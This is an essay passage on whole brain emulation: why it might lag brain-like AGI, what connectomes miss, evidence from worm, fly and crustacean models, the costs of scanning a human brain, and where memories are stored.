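# What could still delay whole brain emulation after brain-like AGI exists

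## What whole brain emulation needs that brain-like AGI does not

Whole brain emulation is proposed software that would reproduce the working of a particular brain well enough to think, remember and learn as its owner would. Neuroscientists want such models for basic research and for testing treatments, and some people hope to outlive their bodies that way. Others support it because they worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do things like original scientific research and invention. They would rather see an emulation of a decent, trusted person running before anyone switches on a mind with unknown motives. Most of them doubt that emulation can arrive before AGI, so the remaining question is how much later it would come. In 2023 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, gave four reasons why the delay might last years even for a team that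 had already finished the most laborious part of the work.

Neurons carry the brain's signals. Each one collects input from other neurons and, when the input is strong enough, sends an electrical pulse called a spike along a fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it acts on the next cells. The human brain has tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion connections, according to *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a round-up of opinions from the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT.

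A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. Making one destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick and image every section under an electron microscope. Software then traces each fibre from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists complete connectomes for a millimetre-long worm and for the adult fruit fly. The largest human sample at that resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which proofreaders have fully checked 104 neurons. No one has yet made the full human connectome that Byrnes takes as given in his argument.

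The same report distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the structure of the writer's brain. An emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a rebuttal of a start-up's claim from March 2026, applies a similar test. It classes a system without an individual's memories or synaptic weights as a generic model, even if the system walks well.

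Brain-like AGI uses learning algorithms similar to the brain's but does not have to copy any person. A learning algorithm is the general procedure by which a brain or program changes with experience. The trained model is what that procedure has built up in one individual, including memories, skills and habits. If a Finnish family and a Korean family swapped newborns, each child would learn the language of the family that raised it, using the same learning algorithm it would have used anyway. Brain-like AGI requires the algorithm and experience from which the machine can build its own trained model, while an emulation requires the algorithm and one person's trained model, read out of the brain tissue more or less intact.

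The brain's trained model is far larger than its design. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns during life (mainly the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum) and a part that supplies innate drives (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem). Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls these the learning subsystem and the steering subsystem. In his November 2023 essay *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes estimates that the whole design has at most hundreds or low thousands of working parts. The genome limits that number, since humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body. The trained model has no such limit. At one byte for each of 100 trillion connections, it would fill 100 terabytes.

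A connectome mostly records the results of learning and gives only indirect evidence of how the learning worked. An emulation team with a perfect wiring diagram would therefore still have to get the learning algorithm from somewhere else.

### Two routes from a scan to a running mind

One school would emulate a brain without needing to know what any of its circuits are for. Its researchers would measure a connectome, along with as much supporting data as they could get, and then experiment on living neurons and organoids (small lumps of brain tissue grown in a dish) until they could predict how every type of neuron responds to its input. Then they would connect all the simulated neurons in software and run the result. Byrnes imagines the code as an endless list, where neuron 782384364 has certain properties and connects to neuron 935783951 through a certain type of synapse.

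*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the field's best-known roadmap, holds that an emulator needs a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its parts change, but little understanding of the system as a whole, according to a summary on the blog Pirates and Revolutionaries (2009). The economist Robin Hanson defended this approach in *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Byrnes quotes at length. Hanson argued that because brains exist to process signals, evolution should have made the variables that carry signals robust and fairly isolated from the cell's other chemistry. Artificial ears and eyes already take advantage of that isolation. He concluded that modeling signal processing well in every cell should reproduce the signal processing of the whole brain. He expected science to understand the cells in enough detail "within a millennium at the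 most".

The other school would have researchers work out how the brain's algorithms operate after the scan, check whether the scan missed anything essential, go back and measure that, and only then build the emulation. The code would look like an unusually complicated machine-learning project, with readable names such as "value function" and "prediction error vector". The scan would supply the huge, unreadable tables of numbers that make the result a particular person. Going back is hard because scanning destroys the brain. A team can learn a general rule from somebody else's tissue, but anything specific to the scanned person is lost unless the preserved remains still hold it.

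Byrnes favours this second route, largely because it makes a bad model easier to fix. A team that knows what a circuit does can see what its model gets wrong and look for the neglected detail that would correct it. Without that knowledge, the team may not notice that the model is bad, and would have no idea what to add if it did.

His most telling example is a group of cells in the hypothalamus that release the hormone oxytocin during breastfeeding. While the young suckle, these neurons fire in synchronised bursts every few minutes, although neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. The behaviour can be described in a sentence, but the neuroscientist Gareth Leng's group and others took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the cells. The computational model that did so, in 2008, relied on chemicals released from dendrites, the branches that a textbook neuron uses for input.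 These researchers had unusually easy access to the cells and knew exactly which behaviour they were trying to explain. A team on the first route would meet puzzles of this kind all over the brain, often without knowing that there was a behaviour to explain.

An earlier essay by Byrnes, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, shows why an AGI developer can leave such puzzles unsolved. A cluster of thirty-odd neurons in crustaceans produces the rhythm that drives part of the gut. According to the book *The Idea of the Brain*, which Byrnes cites without having checked its references, decades of work on the wiring have not fully explained how. But a developer who wants a rhythmic oscillation in an AGI can write one in a line of Python. That substitute will not always be good enough for an emulation, because the precise way a rhythm speeds up or falters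 under stress may be part of what the person is like, even if it is useless to an engineer. In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes doubted that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would yield an emulation that reported feeling like the same person. He suspected that oddly built circuits in the brainstem would be a particular problem.

Randal Koene, a computational neuroscientist who coined the term "whole brain emulation" and founded Carboncopies, came to a similar conclusion from the engineering side. In a 2021 interview on the podcast *Brain Inspired*, he recalled that he used to stress how little one needed to understand beyond the underlying mechanisms, and called that view "a bit naïve". It assumes that the team has collected the right data, converted them correctly into parameters and chosen the right sort of model, and each assumption needs testing. To test a model of the hippocampus,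 a region important for memory, somebody has to know how a human hippocampus works. Only then can anyone test whether the model matches a particular person's hippocampus. Koene did not think that anyone has to understand everything about that person, because the scan can supply the individual details. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) note that every added biological detail requires more data and computing power, and that nobody can say in advance which details are worth including. They propose guiding the choice with tests of the emulated person's skills as well as tests of the neural activity.

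The case against the first route is not conclusive. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built on the fly connectome have correctly predicted neural responses and the functions of circuits for feeding and grooming. Ila Fiete, one of the researchers the McGovern Institute consulted, also sees promise in combining connectomes with machine learning to infer what individual neurons do. She adds that the challenge is to do this for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do, a concern close to Koene's.

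The worm *C. elegans* is the usual cautionary example, because it has only 302 neurons and a well-known wiring diagram, yet no one has emulated it faithfully. Davy Deng, who works on this problem at MIT, concludes that the wiring diagram holds too little information and that researchers should add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the behaving animal. Either school could accept this call for more measurement. The researcher davidad, who has himself worked on emulating the worm, was still hopeful about a human project when Byrnes's essay appeared.

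If Byrnes and Koene are right, though, it more or less follows that brain-like AGI will come before whole brain emulation. A team on the second route will know how to write the brain's learning algorithms before it has an emulation, and somebody will use that knowledge to build AGI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* similarly predicts that researchers will be able to emulate powerful parts or aspects of the human brain well before a whole one. Even if a secretive project got emulations first, Byrnes thought it would keep that lead for a couple of years at most.

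### From a near tie to a delay of years

Byrnes's argument about delay begins with the connectome. He regards mapping a human brain as the hard, slow and expensive step, perhaps a matter of warehouses full of microscopes, and if it still lay ahead when brain-like AGI arrived, emulation would obviously come much later. So suppose that somebody has already done it. On the day researchers understand the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI, they hold the algorithm, and one person's wiring is waiting on a hard drive. Emulation would still lose the race, but it might be close to a tie. He then listed four things that could spoil this:

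1. The natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may be quite unlike the way neurons run them. An AGI can learn in the chip's format from the start, while an emulation team must translate a person's existing memories into it when loading the scan, perhaps with losses.
2. Researchers may spend a substantial period understanding most pieces of the brain's algorithms but not all. AGI developers can fill the holes with substitute parts of their own design, whereas the emulation team stays stuck at the step of working out how the brain operates.
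3. Once researchers understand the algorithms, they may find that an emulation needs molecular data, such as the activity of genes inside neurons, that no connectome records. That would send the team back to measurement, the first step of the job, while an AGI can store its memories wherever its designers choose.
4. An adult's trained model has spent decades learning to run one real brain and body in the real world, and it may suit a simulated body badly. The problem appears late, when the team connects the emulation to a body and surroundings, and an AGI avoids it by learning with whatever body it has.

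Byrnes presented these as possibilities, without giving probabilities or any duration more specific than "years", and he found some more plausible than others. He thinks the theory that memories sit mostly in gene activity is wrong, though a much weaker version seems possible to him. He said the fourth may not be a huge problem, because people adapt to losing a gland or the use of their limbs. He offered no such reassurance about the first two. The second requires the weakest assumption of the four, which is that understanding will arrive piece by piece, as it usually does in biology.

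The delays could also add up, because some of them come one after another. A team can't tell which molecular data it lacks until it understands the circuit that uses them. If it understands the circuit late, it also learns late that the scan was incomplete, and only then can it start a second round of measurement.

### If AGI arrives without brain science

All of this assumes that AGI will come out of neuroscience, which looks doubtful as of December 2026. The strongest AI systems are large language models, which learn from text and then from practice at tasks. Their makers did not need to work out how the cortex learns, and they are not brain-like AGI in the sense used here. However, Byrnes said in 2023 that he did not expect language models to scale to AGI.

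*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, reports predictions from forecasters who follow the leading AI companies. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected the superhuman AI researcher soonest had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

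The biggest influence on Lifland and colleagues' forecast was an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI itself. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, so the exact date depends on an uncertain estimate. Still, Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

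Brain mapping is not moving at that pace. The McGovern Institute cites an estimate of another 10 to 15 years for a mouse connectome, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) says only that human emulation might happen in our lifetime. AGI in 2027 or 2028 would therefore arrive before we had a human connectome or an account of the brain's algorithms, and the case for a near tie between AGI and emulation depends on both.

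Three of Byrnes's obstacles would remain whatever kind of AI arrived first. Memories would still need converting, molecular data could be missing, and a simulated body could fit badly. The problem of substituting for missing parts would get much worse, because most parts would be missing rather than the few Byrnes had in mind. A language model is also an unpromising source of substitutes, since nobody designed its components to do the job of a thalamus or a hypothalamus.

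AGI would also speed up work on emulation by suddenly adding a great many capable researchers. Even AGI built without neuroscience could do neuroscience, and much of the work of turning a scan into an emulation is analysis that software can do. It might even make the first route viable, since a large part of the objection to that route is the labour of characterising one odd cell type after another. Laboratory work would speed up less. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that emulation could arrive several years after AGI, but probably not several months after. Preparing, slicing and scanning a human brain takes months, as do testing on mice and collecting data on how the neurons function, unless simulations can replace most of the physical experiments. If a mouse test exposed a gap in the scanning method, the team would have to start that sequence again.

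## Measuring what a wiring diagram leaves out

Many of the gaps that a mouse test could expose are chemical. An electron microscope shows the outline of every neuron and the position of every synapse, but receptor proteins with quite different effects look alike in its images. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the method also captures very little about which transmitter a neuron releases or which ion channels it has. Even when the wiring is known, the number of synapses between two neurons does not translate directly into the strength of their connection, as Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) point out in *Connectomes*, a review of the field.

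A connectome leaves out these things, or shows them only in part:

- Receptor types determine what a transmitter does to the cell that receives it. When Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) stimulated the worm neuron SAADL for their *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activity fell in the sensory neuron OLLR. SAADL releases acetylcholine, and OLLR has a receptor that responds to acetylcholine by letting chloride through the membrane, which inhibits the cell.
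- Ion channels are pores in the cell membrane. Their types and numbers determine whether a neuron stays silent, fires steadily or fires in bursts when it gets a given input.
- Gap junctions join two cells directly, so that current flows from one into the other without any transmitter. The worm's wiring diagram includes them, but the main computer models of the fly brain do not.
- Neuropeptides are small protein-like molecules that can drift through the fluid between cells. They act on any neuron that has a matching receptor, whether or not a synapse connects it to the source.
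- Glia are the brain's other cells. One type, the astrocyte, regulates how synapses transmit. In the part of the hypothalamus that keeps daily time, astrocytes turn clock genes up and down over the day and influence when the animal moves about.
- Slow receptors, which biologists call metabotropic, start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell instead of opening a channel themselves. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes calls their effects almost arbitrary. They may change a neuron's gene activity, its output of peptides or the rules by which its synapses learn, over almost any length of time.

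The chemicals a neuron releases can also interact. The worm neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases peptides. Some mammalian neurons release an excitatory and an inhibitory transmitter together, and only a recording can show whether the net effect is excitatory or inhibitory.

### Evidence that the omissions matter

Much of a cell's chemistry only keeps it alive, so listing what a wiring diagram leaves out doesn't show that an emulation needs it. To find out, researchers have to compare the wiring with what the neurons do, in a nervous system small enough to make that possible.

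The comparison is simple for the oxytocin neurons that Byrnes cites, because no synapses connect these cells to one another. Normally each cell fires one to three spikes a second, out of step with the others. During suckling, every five minutes or so, all the cells burst together, each firing 50 to 150 spikes within one to three seconds. Researchers first recorded these bursts in lactating rats in the 1970s, according to the review *The interplay between glutamatergic circuits and oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus*. *Emergent Synchronous Bursting of Oxytocin Neuronal Network* (Rossoni, Feng and colleagues, 2008) reproduced them in a model about three decades later.

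Rossoni and colleagues simulated 48 of these cells, with their dendrites grouped into 12 bundles. Each cell had two dendrites, in different bundles. In the model, suckling gradually makes the oxytocin stored in the dendrites ready for release. If a few cells then happen to fire quickly, their dendrites release some of it, which makes neighbouring cells in the same bundles easier to excite. Those cells fire faster and release more oxytocin. Because every cell belongs to two bundles, the burst spreads through the whole group. The oxytocin also causes the cells to produce endocannabinoids, which weaken their incoming synaptic signals, and the store has to build up again before the next burst.

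The simulated cells fired 50 to 70 spikes per burst, about every four minutes, and only while the suckling signal was on. The mechanism also explains the odd finding that injecting GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, can set off a burst in live rats. *Bifurcations of Emergent Bursting in a Neuronal Network*, a 2012 follow-up, traces this to the cells' store of oxytocin, which they use up more slowly when they fire less between bursts. Someone working only from the wiring diagram would have 48 separate cells and no connection strengths to adjust.

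However, Rossoni and colleagues knew what the bursts looked like and tuned their model to match them. Their finding also seems to hold for this type of cell in general, so an emulation team could learn it from other brains.

The crustacean stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that sets the rhythm of part of the gut, raises a harder problem because researchers know its wiring well, yet the wiring doesn't determine the rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced one of its circuits to three model cells and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to almost overwhelming, and chose each cell from five or six versions with different mixtures of ion channels. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. About 20 percent fired in the right order, but only 452,516, or 2.2 percent of all the circuits, had a natural rhythm, which also had to match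 recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as its period and the length of each burst.

Those successful circuits had little in common. Every possible combination of cells appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the strongest value tested. A circuit evidently doesn't need one exact set of values, which helps anyone whose measurements contain errors. But almost 98 percent of the combinations of cells and synapse strengths failed. Prinz and colleagues also show five circuits with identical synapses but very different rhythms, because the cells had different ion channels, so even a perfect measurement of every synapse would not distinguish them.

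Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, tested whether errors in synapses or in ion channels disrupt a circuit more. They built 100 different models of the same circuit, all with a normal rhythm. Each had 27 values for ion channels and seven for synapses. They changed one group of values at a time by random amounts, up to removing or doubling a value, and checked a thousand variants at each level of change. In all 100 models, the rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the ion channels. A connectome of this circuit therefore covers the synapses, where errors matter less, but the opposite could easily be true of a piece of cortex that stores memories in its synapses.

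Real crabs and lobsters seem to vary in the same way as the models. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the quantities that matter to this circuit differ two- to sixfold between individuals. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, questioned the conclusion that real circuits are built from such disparate parts. If Marder is right, the variation matters a great deal for emulation, because the obvious way to fill in missing ion channels is to use the average for each cell type. Prinz and colleagues argue that a circuit's output depends on how its values fit together, so an average taken over many working circuits may not fit the synapses of any of them. Peptides and hormones also act on the neurons constantly. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*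 reports that a mixture of modulators, at moderate concentrations, makes the rhythm more similar across animals. A model that omits the mixture might exaggerate differences that are slight in living animals.

For the worm, Randi and colleagues could compare wiring with signalling across most neurons in the head. They bred worms whose neurons can be activated by purple light and contain a fluorescent protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises, a sign of activity. They held 113 animals still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. This gave them data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, about 6 percent, the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

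Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment, taking the strength of each connection from the connectome, the signs from gene expression and the timing from common assumptions. Pairs of neurons for which the simulation predicted a strong response did tend to respond more strongly. Across all pairs, however, the predicted response sizes were less accurate than guessing the average every time. The researchers next fitted the strengths and signs to the measured responses, without adding any connections. This improved the fit, but it was still poor.

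Some of the missing signals travelled outside the synapses. Stimulating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that it is barely wired to. The shortest routes ran through single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes. In mutants that cannot release peptides in the normal way, the responses shrank or vanished. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons in which stimulating one produced a response in the other in ordinary worms but reliably failed to do so in the mutants. These signals were about as fast as the rest, so peptides do more than slowly adjust the worm's overall state.

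Fifty-three pairs are only 4 percent of the 1,310, although Randi and colleagues think the true number is higher. The wiring also predicted the mutants' responses better than those of ordinary worms, but still badly. Peptides therefore seem to explain a fairly small part of the mismatch. Much of the rest could come from wrong assumptions in the simulation, the state each animal was in, or synapse strengths that images don't show. The engineered worms also crawled at less than a fifth of the normal speed. Peptides may work particularly well in a tiny animal because they don't have far to drift. Mammals have the same kind of machinery, including in the cortex, but the signals might be slower, weaker or more local in a large brain.

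The measured map of signals predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than any model based on wiring. Making such a map requires genetic engineering and aiming a beam of light at one neuron after another, which nobody can do for the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

### How far wiring has taken the fly

If Hanson is right that evolution isolated the brain's signals from the rest of the cell's chemistry, most of the chemistry missing from a wiring diagram will not matter. He adds that most brain signals are spikes, which are especially easy to identify and separate from everything else. The list of things to measure could then be short, however complicated the cell is. Other evidence supports this. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, and the crabs Marder studied maintained their gut rhythm through large changes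 in temperature and acidity.

The argument separates signals from everything else without saying which variables are signals. Oxytocin released from a dendrite is a signal, and evolution may have protected it as well as any spike, but it does not appear in the wiring diagram. Artificial ears are also an easier case than an artificial brain, because they pass their output to a living brain that can learn to use an imperfect signal. Byrnes suspects that the list of strange components is long. One of his examples is the synaptic triad in the thalamus, where three neurons meet instead of the usual two and one of them sends its output through a dendrite. If there are about as many strange components as there are circuits, describing the components first saves no work.

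The best evidence for a short list of extra measurements comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated its central brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. All the neurons followed the same rule, in which input adds up, leaks away and triggers a spike if the total reaches a threshold. Each neuron excited or inhibited its targets depending on which transmitter it was predicted to release. Most of the constants came from earlier fly research. The only one Shiu and colleagues had to fit was how far a single synapse shifts the next cell's voltage, which they set at 0.275 millivolts.

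When the simulated taste neurons for sugar were switched on, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fired in every run. When the connection strengths were shuffled at random, it fired in one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

In a broader test, the team used the model to predict which of 106 cell types in the feeding region would make the proboscis extend if activated. It picked 11, and 10 of them did so when the team activated them with light in living flies, as did four of the other 95. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91 percent were right. This figure somewhat overstates the model's skill, since always predicting "no movement" would have been right for 92 of the 106 cell types. Without that test, the model was still right 84 percent of the time, and some of its successes were surprising. It correctly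 predicted that a group of taste neurons that researchers had linked to a liking for weak salt would suppress feeding. In the circuit for grooming the antennae, it predicted that certain touch neurons would barely activate a cell they connect to directly, and recordings confirmed this.

The model's failures are just as useful for deciding what to measure. Its neurons are silent unless stimulated, so it misses cases where one inhibitory cell silences another and so releases a third from inhibition. It also failed on the Usnea cell type, which is essential for feeding. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs for processing peptides, feeding changed in the same way as when they silenced the cell. They expect the model to do badly wherever neuromodulation or signalling outside synapses is extensive, and they do not trust its absolute firing rates.

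Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, added a second source of information, knowledge of what the circuit is for. Their model of the fly's motion pathways has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all neurons of one type behave alike, which left 734 unknown numbers. To find them, they trained the network to detect motion in video clips, without showing it any recordings from a fly. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the fly's eye respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Together, the ten versions correctly predicted which change each cell type responds to, for all 32 types for which experiments have established the answer. They also identified the cells that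 detect motion in a particular direction.

The network needed both the full wiring and training. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, it correctly predicted cells' preferences for brighter or dimmer light but did badly on direction of motion. When it was trained with only a coarse map of which cell types connect, it did badly on both. It also needed to know whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, which Lappalainen and colleagues worked out using measurements of transmitters and receptors, so even this success of connectomics used some molecular data.

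T4c neurons, which respond to upward motion, show how much the wiring can leave undetermined. The 50 trained versions all had the same wiring, but T4c preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and no direction in the rest. The average error on the training task was only 0.4 percent higher for the downward group than for the upward group. A single recording from a T4c cell would rule out the wrong versions and also settle how two of its input cell types respond, so a few well-chosen measurements might replace many others.

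Lappalainen and colleagues also studied why the method works, using artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. When each neuron connected to 10 percent of its possible partners, a copy made from the wiring and the task matched the original's activity with a typical correlation of 0.85. At 80 percent, the correlation was 0.38. Adding a rough estimate of connection strengths raised it above 0.9 in both cases. Real brains are sparsely connected, which is encouraging, but the method needs a task to train on, and nobody could specify one for much of the human brain.

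A person can sometimes work out what a neural circuit does from its wiring diagram alone. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, studied the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system and predicted that these cells help the fly see shapes. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from living flies later confirmed his account of one group of these cells.

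Wiring may have predicted neural responses so much better in the fly than in the worm because the tests were quite different. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether neurons on routes from a sense organ to a muscle would respond at all. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly every neuron responds to every other. An emulation that has to think like a particular person probably needs to pass something closer to the worm test, over far longer periods than either group studied. Still, the fly results suggest measuring cell type and the sign of each connection first, and measuring peptides later, in the circuits that turn out to depend on them.

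### Scanning the structure and the chemistry

Electron microscopes can easily resolve a synapse, but they are poor at identifying molecules. Technicians can attach markers to specific proteins, though only one or two in each section. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would take about 240,000 microscope-years, or 48,000 microscopes running for five years. At $500,000 to $10 million each, the microscopes would cost between $24 billion and $480 billion.

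Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that a light microscope can show details that were previously too small to see. Technicians infuse the tissue with a gel that swells and pulls everything apart evenly, to about 20 times its original size. Antibodies with fluorescent tags can label particular proteins in the same tissue, including different types of receptor. One imaging pass can distinguish four to six labels, and researchers have reached about 20 by washing the labels out and staining again.

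LICONN, the most advanced method of this kind for tracing neurons, imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a microscope that never stopped could cover about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging one would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years, several times more than with electron microscopes. But LICONN used a standard microscope that nobody had optimised for speed. Another design, ExA-SPIM, records 56 times faster, and optics that fast would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, the 16,000 microscopes needed to finish in one year would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion. However, ExA-SPIM reaches its speed at a resolution too coarse for tracing every neuron, and nobody has yet combined it with LICONN's way of preparing tissue.

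Every further round of staining means imaging the whole brain again. With five labels per pass, the totals are:

| Proteins labelled | Imaging passes | Microscope-years at LICONN's speed | Microscope-years with optics 56 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 900,000 | 16,000 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.6 million | 64,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 18 million | 320,000 |
| 200 | 40 | 36 million | 640,000 |

The last two rows go well beyond anything done with this technique, and tissue might not survive so many rounds. They matter because Schons thinks hundreds of molecular labels could be necessary. In that case, even with the faster optics, expansion microscopy would lose its advantage in microscope time over electron microscopy, though it would still provide chemical information that electron microscopes cannot. A short list of proteins would therefore save a great deal of money. If five labels are enough to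 identify each neuron's type, and its other proteins can be predicted from that type, only one pass is needed.

Imaging is also only part of the work. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, one pass over a human brain produces about a billion terabytes of data, from which software would extract a few thousand terabytes of useful wiring information. People then have to correct the tracing. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they checked. At that rate, checking 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours.

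Reconstructing neurons is quickly getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. The Wellcome Trust estimate for the mouse included $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading alone. Schons now thinks the entire mouse map could cost $100 million and take five years. He bases this on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes that give neurons distinct colours, and PATHFINDER, Google's tracing program. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest map so far, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly.

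### When a scan has missed something

With either kind of microscope, the team may not notice a missing marker until the emulation behaves strangely, long after the scan has destroyed the brain. If the missing information is a general rule, such as how oxytocin cells synchronise, the team loses time, perhaps years, but it can still use the scan.

Missing information about what was unique to that brain is a much worse problem. If human neurons vary as much as those of Marder's crabs, and each neuron's ion channels suit its own synapses, then nobody else's tissue can supply the missing values. The same would be true of any memories that a person stored in gene activity. If the proteins are still in the gel and the team has kept every piece, it could stain and image the brain again, which would take another 16,000 microscope-years with the faster optics. If the preparation washed out or destroyed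 the molecules, imaging the brain again would not recover the missing values.

The team might instead try to calculate the missing values by searching for ones that make the circuits work, much as Lappalainen and colleagues did for the fly's eye. But Prinz and colleagues found 452,516 ways to produce a normal rhythm with three cells. A search could well produce a working brain with a changed personality, and the team couldn't detect the change from the scan.

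It would be much safer to find out which molecules matter before scanning a person. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, then testing which details a faithful emulation can omit. Mice would come next, because studies of those animals cannot answer every question about a mammal's brain. As of December 2026, no one has a complete connectome of a mouse, let alone one with proteins labelled throughout.

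If a human brain is preserved well enough, researchers can slice, swell and stain it years later, when those results have given them a better idea of what to look for. But someone has to choose the fixative at the time of death, and that choice limits which molecules will still be there to stain.

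## Finding where long-term memories are stored

Which molecules a fixative has to preserve depends mainly on where the brain stores long-term memories, because no one else's tissue can supply a person's memories. If they are stored in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, a good structural scan already captures them. If a large part is stored in RNA or in chemical marks on DNA, an electron microscope could image every synapse and still miss that part.

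Long-term memories are stored in something that survives when brain activity stops. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient deeply and stop the circulation, which silences the brain, and patients still have their memories afterwards. In animals, drugs that block the making of new proteins disrupt a memory if researchers give them during training or soon after it, but have no effect six or more days later. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) lists the candidates for this lasting trace, or engram. Learning could change the receptors at a synapse, add new synapses, alter proteins or the marks on DNA, or adjust the ion channels that make a whole cell more or less excitable. It could also change the insulation around nerve fibres or the mesh of molecules that surrounds some neurons. Several of these changes may hold the same memory, in which case researchers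 could recover it from one even if their scan missed another.

### The case for synapses

Most neuroscientists think that learning strengthens some synapses, weakens others, adds a few and removes a few, and that the resulting pattern is the memory. The most striking evidence comes from mouse experiments that began in 2012. Researchers engineer the mice so that neurons active during a chosen period, such as while a mouse learns to fear a certain cage, start making a light-sensitive protein. Later they shine light into the hippocampus, which activates only those neurons, and the mouse freezes even though it is somewhere else. Other teams have since used related methods to erase memories, create false ones and link separate ones. *What is memory?* (Poo et al., 2016) describes a "clear consensus" that engrams, the physical traces of memories, sit in specific groups of synapses.

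But the light activates the whole neuron, including its nucleus, so these experiments identify the cells that take part in a memory without showing what has changed in them. Experiments that erase particular synapses are better evidence for the synaptic view, but there are fewer of them.

For *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025), researchers permanently labelled neurons that were active while mice learned to fear something, then reconstructed part of the hippocampus under an electron microscope. The labelled neurons showed no strong tendency to connect to each other, contrary to the textbook slogan that neurons that fire together wire together. Searching that tissue for a tightly connected group of memory cells would therefore have failed. The labelled neurons had gained connections through multi-synaptic boutons, which are swellings on a nerve fibre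 that each contact several spines, the small knobs on dendrites that receive input. They gained these connections regardless of whether the receiving cells had been active during the learning.

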